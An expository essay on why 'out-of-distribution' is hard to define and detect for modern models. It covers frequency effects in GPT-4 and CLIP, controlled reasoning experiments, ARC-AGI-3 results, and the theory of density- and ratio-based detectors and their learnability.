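Training data can cover a task and still contain very few examples of it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether this matters by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 common and rare versions of the same task. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Examples with a shift of three are common because Julius Caesar used it, while a shift of two is rare, although the same procedure decodes both. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

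| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76 | Shift of 2 | 2 |
| Encode in a secret language | Pig Latin (adds "-ay") | 39 | Invented variant (adds "-uv") | 13 |
| Form an acronym | First letters of the words | 76 | Second letters | 3 |
| Apply a linear function | (9/5)*x* + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33 | (7/5)*x* + 31 | 0 |
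| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse alphabetical order | 32 |
| Sort numbers | Descending order | 80 | Ascending order | 82 |

Sorting numbers serves as a control. In C4, a public collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order outnumber mentions of reverse alphabetical order by about 150 to 1, but mentions of descending order are only about 1.5 times as common as mentions of ascending order. GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly between the two orders for words but hardly at all for numbers, as one would expect if frequency were the cause.

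GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was ordinary English but 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The input is a jumble of letters in both cases, so a detector that uses only the input could easily miss the difference.

The results also suggest that accuracy does not depend simply on whether a task appears in the training data. McCoy and colleagues made up the "-uv" language, which does not occur in natural text, yet GPT-4 encoded 13% of sentences in it correctly. It encoded only 2% correctly with the shift of two, which does occur on the web. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the comparison is loose, but having some examples in the training data did not guarantee success.

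OpenAI does not publish its training data, so McCoy and colleagues counted examples in C4 and in another public collection, the Pile. The order of the results did not always match the counts. A shift of 13 is by far the most common cipher in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have a different mix of documents from C4. They also did not have the model work step by step, which can raise accuracy considerably. They claim that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, not that models are incapable of rare tasks. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current models.

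Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar relationship for images. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly objects such as goldfish and hats, and counted how many training pairs showed each one. A pair counted if the concept appeared in the caption and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text. For CLIP, average accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency *n*:

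$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

Suppose *b* is 10 points and CLIP recognizes a concept 30% of the time after training on 100 pictures of it. It would then need 1,000 pictures to reach 40% and 10,000 to reach 50%. Udandarao and colleagues used the pruning method from the earlier CLIP experiments to remove the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets. The relationship still held, so near copies of the test pictures do not explain it. It also appeared in models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

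Over two-thirds of the concepts made up a negligible part of the training data, which undercuts the premise about coverage. The web may include nearly everything, but many things appear too rarely for a model to learn much about them. To test the effect, Udandarao and colleagues gathered 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although the more capable models seemed to be closing the gap. Some of the drop may have another cause, since a wormsnake is hard to tell from other small brown snakes however many pictures a model has seen.

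The study also partly addresses the problem of secrecy. The same concepts tended to be common in four training collections that were gathered in different ways and ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. A concept that is rare in a public collection is therefore probably rare in a private one too, and models trained on private collections also did badly on the 290 rare concepts. But the straight line describes averages over many concepts of similar frequency, so it supports a warning such as "expect more mistakes on uncommon snakes" better than a judgment about a single picture.

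Asking how common an input is preserves much of what people wanted from the term "out-of-distribution". An outsider who cannot tell whether an input is inside the training distribution can often tell that it is uncommon, and uncommon inputs tend to produce more errors. However, frequency does not give a yes-or-no answer, so a developer has to decide how rare is too rare and cannot do so from the data alone.

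### Controlled training

Researchers can also restore an exact boundary by training a model on data they made themselves. The experiments that retrained CLIP without drawings came close to this for images. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to test whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, works on problems that differ from those in training.

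Zhao, Tan and colleagues built problems from short strings of letters and two operations. Rotation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string and the result. The models were trained only on such problems, so the researchers knew exactly which combinations were in each model's training data. The table shows how often the whole response was correct.

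| Test condition | Trained on | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | rotate + rotate | rotate + rotate | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | rotate + rotate, rotate + shift, shift + rotate | shift + shift | 0.01% |
| One unknown operation | rotate + rotate | rotate + shift | 0% |
| Only unknown operations | rotate + rotate | shift + shift | 0% |

The zeros in the last two rows are not surprising, because training only on rotations gives a model no information about what the symbol for shifting means. The new combination is a fairer test, because the model was trained on both operations. It wrote the reasoning steps correctly every time but almost never reached the right answer. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. In these experiments, "out-of-distribution" has a precise meaning and predicts failure almost perfectly.

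The result is much less certain for models trained on the web. Zhao, Tan and colleagues got similar results from models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, so size alone made little difference within that range. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the artificial problems and saw the same general pattern. Before fine-tuning, those models had answered the problems at random, which suggests that pretraining had not covered them. But testing a fine-tuned model on a new symbol is different from explaining the operation to a chatbot in plain English. Explanations did not always help in 2023, when GPT-4 had trouble with rare ciphers even though its prompts named the shift and gave an example. Still, the small models' nearly total failure is too extreme to use as a forecast for large ones.

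The paper's theory is also hard to apply to web data. It measures the difference Δ between training and test distributions by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any set of inputs. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions with no overlap have a distance of 1. If *B* is the largest possible loss on one problem, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss on the test distribution satisfies

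$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *R̂* is the average loss on the *n* training examples. Once Δ exceeds one half, the right-hand side is larger than *B*, and the inequality only says that the loss will not exceed its maximum. At web scale this happens with almost any specific use. Suppose that questions about mortgages make up one in ten thousand of a billion training documents. A test consisting only of mortgage questions has a distance of at least 0.9999 from the training data, although the model has learned from 100,000 similar documents. The measure puts a well-covered specialty and a task that the model has never met at practically the same distance.

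Another finding supports the argument that outsiders cannot tell which inputs are out of distribution for a large model. Zhao, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data of which about 0.015% came from an unfamiliar combination of operations, and the model quickly learned to handle that combination. If so few examples are enough, anyone trying to classify an input would need to know whether the model's training data contain a handful of similar cases. Zhao, Tan and colleagues list the secrecy of commercial training data as a limit on how precisely anyone can test their account.

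### What evaluators do instead

Evaluators who need to know whether a model can handle something new now mostly look for evidence that a particular test is new in a particular respect, rather than trying to describe the model's whole training distribution.

When the training data are public, researchers can search them. They have searched LAION for near copies of test sketches and counted ciphers in C4. Searching works well for finding sample contamination but less well for domain contamination, which is hard to define and to look for in billions of documents. When a model's training data are closed, researchers can only search a public collection as a substitute.

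Evaluators can also use problems that first appeared after the developer stopped collecting training data, since these cannot have leaked into it. This approach requires a reliable cutoff date for every stage of training and a way to keep the model from looking up the answer. More importantly, a recent problem may call for the same method as hundreds of older ones, so the model may still have trained on problems of the same type.

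The most ambitious approach, used in the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI benchmarks, is to invent tasks and keep them private. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees small grids of coloured cells before and after some change and has to work out the rule. The foundation kept the scoring tasks secret and made each one different from the others and from anything on the web. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that this no longer suffices. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar tasks and train on the solutions, so that the private tasks fall among examples the model has practised. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning mentioned the colours that ARC tasks assign to each number, although the prompt gave only the numbers. The model had evidently encountered the format before, though the specific tasks may have been new to it.

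The foundation's remedy is to make private test sets out-of-distribution relative to the public examples. This use of the term avoids most of the five-step argument, because the designers published the reference examples and can inspect all of them. It is also limited, because it covers only the public examples and not the rest of the model's training data.

ARC-AGI-3 applies the idea to small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, cultural symbols and resemblance to existing video games. They also tested whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably shared too much. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people could solve every game.

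When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These scores come from the Standard harness, software that connects every company's model to the games through the same minimal interface.

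The percentages measure how efficiently a player completes levels, not the share of games it solves. According to The Decoder, the score for each level is the number of actions a skilled first-time human player needed divided by the number the player took, squared. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1% for the level. The near-zero scores in March therefore reflect inefficient play as well as unsolved levels.

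Scores also depend on how much a model can remember. Under OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test but 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with similar settings. The games were equally new to the model in both runs, so much of its apparent inability to handle novelty came from repeatedly losing its earlier reasoning.

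The rise still counts against the view that language models can only repeat patterns from training. Astra had to work out rules it had not been told, and with OpenAI's context management it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could solve the games. The near-total failure of small models on new combinations of letter operations does not predict what the largest models can do.

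It is harder to say how unfamiliar the games were by September, because the foundation had published the format and a set of example games in March, and developers had months to train on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, but notes that nothing shows it trained on the actual test games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of that genre, though his test cannot show what Anthropic used. One benchmark can't prove much, but comparisons like this could separate skill at new games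 in general from skill at games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

The same doubt applies to Astra. A high score on the private games could come from broad generalization, practice on many similar games, or both, just as CLIP's accuracy on sketches could have before researchers controlled its training data. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in which people use AI systems. The benchmark rewards only solving games, so a developer could not tell from even a perfect score whether the model can detect tasks it cannot solve.

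## The argument that detection was badly posed from the start

Li and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution detection was unsound even when training sets were small and known, before the size of web collections made it hard to say what lies outside them. In their view, a developer who has inspected every training picture still can't find outliers reliably with the usual scores, and models pretrained on the web have the same fault. They call detecting outliers with classifiers trained on in-distribution (ID) data "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". In their experiments, ID data means the labelled data for the task, regardless of what the network was pretrained on. *Position* (2025), the version for the ICML conference, directs this criticism at supervised classifiers in its title.

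### What the usual scores measure

A detector should tell whether an input comes from a different distribution than the reference data. Feature-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far the network's features for the input are from its features for the training examples. Logit-based scores, such as MSP, measure the classifier's confidence in its choice of label. Unusual features and low confidence often occur together, since a strange picture tends to produce both. Li and colleagues looked for cases where one occurs without the other.

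A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached about 95% accuracy. The Mahalanobis score separated pictures of dogs from the in-distribution pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A network can tell cats from vehicles by fur and ears, which dogs also have. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, so a better distance formula would not have helped much.

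Sometimes the features do contain the difference, but the score gives too much weight to other features. Li and colleagues tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, with several OOD sets. One set, ImageNet-OOD, takes its pictures from ImageNet-21k but excludes classes that overlap in meaning with ImageNet's usual 1,000. For each OOD set, they used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the ID and OOD features varied most. They computed the Mahalanobis score from only the top 32 to 256 directions, using whichever number worked best. The AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. However, they needed the OOD pictures to choose the directions, and the choice did not transfer to other OOD sets. With one vision transformer, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on the plants and animals of iNaturalist.

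Logit-based scores can also mistake ambiguous ID images for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several listed objects, such as a keyboard next to a mouse, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the ID data, logit-based scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers can also be as confident on OOD images as on ID images. For example, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

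To see how common such errors are, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks, including CLIP and DINOv2 models, using ImageNet as the ID set and three OOD sets. MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and three other logit-based scores also averaged over 60%. These averages combine weak and strong networks; on ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83% of the images with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. The figures also don't cover distance-based scores, which worked better than MSP with DINOv2 in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

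Li and colleagues found the same problem in text, though that example is weaker. They used a BART language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 96.3% on ID sentence pairs, and the logit-based scores accepted as ID at least 95% of the pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift, and high confidence is appropriate when the model labels the pairs correctly.

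### What larger models leave unsolved

Li and colleagues also asked whether scale would remove these errors. They compared twelve networks of different sizes. To estimate how well any detector could do with each network's features, they trained a linear classifier, which they call the Oracle, on both ID and OOD features and tested it on new ones. An ordinary detector has no OOD examples, so it should do worse.

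With ImageNet as ID and ImageNet-OOD as OOD, the Oracle's AUROC for the largest DINOv2 model was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. This means that in more than 5% of pairs, the Oracle ranked the OOD picture as more familiar than the ID one. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, meaning that no method that uses these features can remove it. That is a little strong, because the Oracle can draw only flat boundaries in feature space, and a detector with curved boundaries might do better. Li and colleagues themselves describe the Oracle as a proxy for the best possible detector.

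The best of six standard scores did consistently worse than the Oracle, and choosing the right directions for the Mahalanobis score closed much of the gap. The larger networks therefore represented much of the difference between ID and OOD images, but the scores did not use it well. Pretraining had supplied some of the missing information, and part of the problem was now knowing which information to use.

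In a wider comparison of 54 networks, the AUROC of MSP rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from that collection. This fits the earlier evidence that a network more easily rejects classes it learned to name in pretraining.

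### Attempts to repair the classifier

Researchers have tried to repair the classifier while keeping the approach. Combining feature-based and logit-based scores helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere, because both kinds of score can fail on the same inputs.

Another idea is to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to know which model is right. Developers often estimate it by training several networks and checking where they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate. With unlimited pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, it would vanish, even though the model could still encounter other objects. They trained a linear classifier on these three classes with an approximate Bayesian method, and detection became worse as they added data. The objection is strongest for simple models like this one, where a few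 parameters determine the predictions on every input. Flexible networks that agree on all ID pictures can still disagree on others.

Outlier exposure adds pictures from outside the listed classes to the training data and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the labels when it sees them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

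Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, *u* gives every class the same probability, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. Li and colleagues applied this objective to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes under covariate shift, because the classifier had learned to make low-confidence predictions for a wide range of pictures, including some it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

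A developer can also add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines. Two classes are a very small sample of everything else, so the failure isn't surprising, but even with a larger sample, a developer has to guess what to include.

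### Why a density model is not enough

All of these repairs start from a classifier. A detector can instead use a generative model to estimate the density *p*(*x*) of the ID data, which is high where inputs are concentrated, and reject inputs with low density. This seems to address the question more directly, but when Nalisnick and colleagues trained such a model on CIFAR-10, it gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures.

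Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that this result should not have surprised anyone. Suppose the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. The OOD points lie close to 0, where the ID density is highest. A perfect model of the ID data therefore assigns them higher density than most ID points, and its AUROC is only 0.06. Density can identify points that are rare under the ID distribution, but OOD points don't have to be rare under it.

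Bayes' rule gives the right score. If a share α of inputs is OOD, the probability that an input *x* is one of them is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, r(x)}{\alpha\, r(x) + 1 - \alpha}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

This probability rises with the ratio *r*(*x*), so the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as their probability of being OOD. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score misses fewer OOD inputs at a given false-alarm rate. The ratio therefore gives the highest possible AUROC. ID data are enough to estimate its denominator, but the numerator requires an assumption about the outliers.

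An example from Li and colleagues shows how much this matters. The ID data follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow N(2, 1). Ranking by the true ID density is the same as ranking by distance from 0. An ID point *X* ranks as more familiar than an OOD point *Y* if |*X*| < |*Y*|, which happens when *Y* − *X* and *Y* + *X* have the same sign. These are independent normal variables with mean 2 and variance 2, and each is positive with probability Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. Hence

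$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{density}} = \Phi(\sqrt{2})^2 + \big(1-\Phi(\sqrt{2})\big)^2 \approx 0.855$$

The ratio is *r*(*x*) = exp(2*x* − 2), which rises with *x*, so the best detector treats larger numbers as more suspicious. It ranks a pair correctly when *X* < *Y*:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{ratio}} = P(X < Y) = \Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.921$$

The two scores conflict for negative numbers. At *x* = −3, the density is very low, so a density detector flags it as OOD. But −3 is about 3,000 times more probable under the ID distribution than under the OOD one.

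The ratio does better only if the assumption about the outliers is correct. The table shows how the same two scores perform if the outliers are elsewhere.

| Score | Outliers from N(2, 1) | Outliers from N(−2, 1) | Half from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ID density | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Ratio that assumes N(2, 1) | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.500 |

When outliers are equally likely on either side, the correct ratio is proportional to cosh(2*x*), which rises with distance from 0, so ranking by density is best. Density is therefore a reasonable hedge here, but using it amounts to assuming that the outliers surround the ID data.

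A better density model is not necessarily a better detector. In the same example, suppose a developer models the ID data as N(μ, 1). The best fit is μ = 0, but the best detector has μ far below zero, because the model then ranks smaller numbers as more familiar, as the ratio does. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real features. The Mahalanobis score corresponds to a density model with one cloud of points per class. As they made these clouds more spherical, the model fitted new ImageNet features worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better.

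The level of detail a density model learns also affects which pictures it flags as outliers. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, an average dog breed is 100 times rarer than an average cat breed. A model that learns the breeds treats nearly every dog as an outlier, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect pictures of furniture.

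### Densities change with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give another reason to distrust density. The density of an input depends on how someone chose to record it. If an invertible function *f* converts each number *x* to a new scale, the density becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

The density falls where the new scale spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Suppose a microphone records sound intensity, and the density of ID recordings is 0.3 at an intensity of 1 and 0.1 at an intensity of 4, so the louder recording looks less familiar. If an engineer stores the natural logarithm of the intensity instead, *f*′(*x*) is 1/*x*, and the densities become 0.3 and 0.4. The louder recording now looks more familiar, although the sounds are the same.

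Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether a detector flags an input should not depend on the coordinates used to represent it. They prove that density does depend on them. Under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can make the density uniform, so that no input stands out, or produce almost any other ranking. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

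Ordinary data formats can mislead a density detector, even though developers rarely choose coordinates for that purpose. Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them black or almost black. About one in a thousand was white, and about one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey. A person sees white specks on a black background. But the black shades filled a region of colour space 1,000 times as large as the white shades, so the two had the same density, and a density detector picked out only the grey.

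The ratio *r*(*x*) avoids this problem because a change of coordinates multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The exact proofs apply to continuous inputs, but Le Lan and Dinh point out that text has a similar difficulty because its probabilities depend on how a developer splits it into tokens.

Some researchers prefer to ask whether an input is typical. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all points from a standard normal distribution lie about 100 units from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. A test based on distance from the centre would therefore reject a point at the centre. But Li and colleagues note that the average of a point's coordinates is also nearly constant, at about 0, and by that measure the centre is typical. The in-distribution data don't determine which property matters, so a developer has to decide.

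### What in-distribution examples can teach

Learning theory offers a more general way to ask whether the task is well posed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended their 2022 conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They considered an algorithm *A* that receives *n* ID examples *S* and no OOD examples. Detection is learnable for a family of ID and OOD distributions if some algorithm satisfies

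$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R(A(S))\big] - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every pair of distributions in the family. Here *R* is the expected loss from wrong labels, false alarms and missed outliers, and 𝓗 is the set of classifiers from which the algorithm can choose. As examples accumulate, the algorithm has to come arbitrarily close to the best classifier in 𝓗, whichever pair it faces.

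If the family contains every possible pair of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) distributions, detection is not learnable for any set of classifiers that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. This is because the two distributions can overlap. Where they do, the better decision depends on how common the OOD inputs are, which can't be learned from ID examples.

Fang, Li and colleagues proved that even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable over the full set of such pairs. This happens when the set of classifiers has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), includes classifiers that accept unlimited numbers of different inputs, and includes, for every input, a classifier that rejects it. In ordinary supervised learning, limited flexibility usually makes a task learnable. Standard neural networks generally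 meet all three conditions when inputs are continuous. The researchers found similar limits when they measured success by AUROC.

They also proved that detection is learnable in some cases. For fully connected networks and distributions that do not overlap, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the result offers little practical reassurance. An algorithm could succeed by accepting only pictures it had already seen, once it had seen nearly all that could occur, and the usual ImageNet format allows 256 to the power of 150,528 possible pictures.

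A more useful result applies when the number of ID distributions is finite. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single classifier can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result on both the ID data and every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the outliers clearly differ from the ID images in subject and style. They do not expect any one algorithm to work everywhere.

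Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked whether a weaker definition of learnability would give more positive results. They let the algorithm choose any rule for accepting inputs and let the number of examples it needs depend on the ID distribution. The table summarizes their results. The last column shows whether one sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for every pair of distributions that meets the condition.

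| Assumption about the ID and OOD data | Learnable with enough examples | Sample size known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum width separates them | Yes | Only if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Only if the ID region has a known maximum size |
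| They do not overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the ID data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Without further assumptions, any finite set of examples is compatible with many ID distributions. A detector that accepts inputs lying between the examples will accept any outliers there, while one that rejects such inputs may reject most ID inputs. If a share α of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of ID and OOD distributions that do not overlap. When one input in ten is OOD, that limit is 9%, compared with 10% for a system that accepts everything. The analysis also disproved a conjecture by Fang, Li and colleagues that detection could be learned if the set of available rules had limited flexibility and included one that made no errors.

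A simple detector does work if a gap of known width separates ID inputs from outliers. It accepts any input that is closer to a training example than the width of the gap, so it never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as examples accumulate. This rule resembles the nearest-neighbour score, so the result gives that score some theoretical support.

However, a learnable problem may still require an unrealistic amount of data. For convex ID regions with a density, Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts inputs inside the convex hull of the training examples. Balestriero and colleagues had found that only 1% of ImageNet test pictures fell inside that hull using 30 features. At such sample sizes, the method would reject nearly everything, though the theorem guarantees that it would succeed with enough data.

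### Different meanings of a different distribution

The theorems also show how much depends on which other distributions count as OOD. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize the common definition of OOD data as data from any distribution that differs from the reference. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and offer researchers a template for stating which shifts their work covers. They worry that people will mistake progress on one kind of shift for progress on OOD data in general. For example, in Li and colleagues' test, outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes but made the classifier worse at recognizing familiar ones under covariate shift.

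A difference between distributions may also reveal little about a single input. In the example with N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), the value 1 is equally probable under both. A detector that sees only this value can only rely on how common outliers are.

### When detection is well posed

A defender of detection can accept all of these results and still reply that developers seldom face every possible distribution. The owner of a food classifier can expect selfies, pets and blurry receipts, and can collect examples from user uploads. The task then becomes the ordinary problem of estimating a ratio between two known kinds of data. Fort and colleagues' detector improved greatly with a single picture from each OOD class, and even Li and colleagues' extra class worked for outliers similar to its training examples.

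Developers without such examples can use a stand-in for the outliers. Zhang and Wischik show that many existing methods already do this. Some train a second model on a broad collection of other pictures, and another uses the size of a compressed image file, on the assumption that outliers are simple. Using density alone amounts to assuming that outliers are spread evenly over the whole space. Even a score based on the classifier's uncertainty is equivalent to a ratio, with outliers assumed to be more common where the classifier is less sure. On this reading, a developer can ask whether the unstated assumptions behind the classic scores suit the application.

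Pretraining may help to pose the task properly. One language-model method subtracts a pretrained model's log-probability for an input from a fine-tuned model's, using the pretrained model to represent outliers. A model of general web text plausibly describes what people might send to a bank's chatbot besides banking questions. The method is less suited to detecting inputs that are rare on the web, because the pretrained model also gives them low probability.

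The impossibility theorems also concern the worst case. They require one algorithm to succeed on every pair of distributions in a very large family, whereas a company needs a detector that works for one product and a limited range of users. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap between ID and OOD inputs. Li and colleagues do not claim that the task is impossible either. They fault the usual detectors for relying on networks that never learned to make distinctions people make easily, such as telling a dog from a cat.

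This defence is strongest for foreseeable outliers, but Amodei and colleagues were worried about situations that a developer did not foresee. Li and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new kinds of objects. A developer can assume that a gap separates the new objects from familiar ones, but can't check this without examples of the new objects. The assumption failed for the dogs, which look different from cats but had almost no gap separating them from cats in the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

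Even a detector that correctly identified every outlier might not meet a developer's needs. In experiments reported in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), very good OOD results gave a false impression of safety, and comparing detectors on OOD data did not identify the one that best caught the model's errors.

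## Defining the unfamiliar by the task instead of the training data

A network pretrained on the web has probably processed millions of selfies, so a food classifier built on it could accept a selfie if it only compared uploads with the training data. Researchers who consider detection well-posed therefore choose a different reference. Some use a list of class names, and others use the inputs that a particular model answers correctly. Engineers in regulated industries often start from a written statement of the conditions in which a system may operate. These definitions of "out-of-distribution" do not depend on secret training data, but they lead to different decisions about the same input.

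### A list of class names

In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definitions of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not fit CLIP. One definition counts an input as OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and another if the model cannot or should not generalize to it. CLIP's knowledge is so broad that a user cannot tell from either definition which pictures to exclude. They instead count a picture as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user names. However, the 2026 survey of foundation models by Yang and colleagues still defines OOD inputs by their difference from the training distribution.

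Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, had already built a detector on the class-list definition. Their method, maximum concept matching (MCM), needs no training and builds on zero-shot classification:

1. CLIP computes the cosine similarity *s*ᵢ between the picture and a caption for each of the *K* class names that the user supplies.
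2. A softmax with temperature τ turns the similarities into shares that add up to one. The largest share is the score:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

3. The system accepts the picture if the score reaches a threshold, and gives it the name with the highest similarity.

Suppose the names are "cat", "dog" and "car", the temperature is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.45. A photograph of a zebra has similarities of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 to the three captions. The exponentials are 7.39, 6.69 and 6.05, so the score is 7.39/20.13, or 0.37, and the system rejects the picture. The user then adds "zebra", which has a similarity of 0.30 and an exponential of 20.09. The score rises to 20.09/40.21, or 0.50, and the system accepts the same picture, although the model and its training data have not changed.

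The score also depends on how the user words the list. If the user adds both "zebra" and "plains zebra", each with a similarity of 0.30, the two names split the probability. The score falls to 0.33 and the system rejects the zebra again, although two names now fit it.

The temperature of 0.1 makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but Ming and colleagues used 1 in most of their experiments, which makes the shares much more even. They estimated that with 100 classes, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures is about 0.011, barely above the 0.010 each class would get if all similarities were equal. A developer who changes the list of classes therefore has to set the threshold again, which normally requires some ID pictures even though the method needs none for training.

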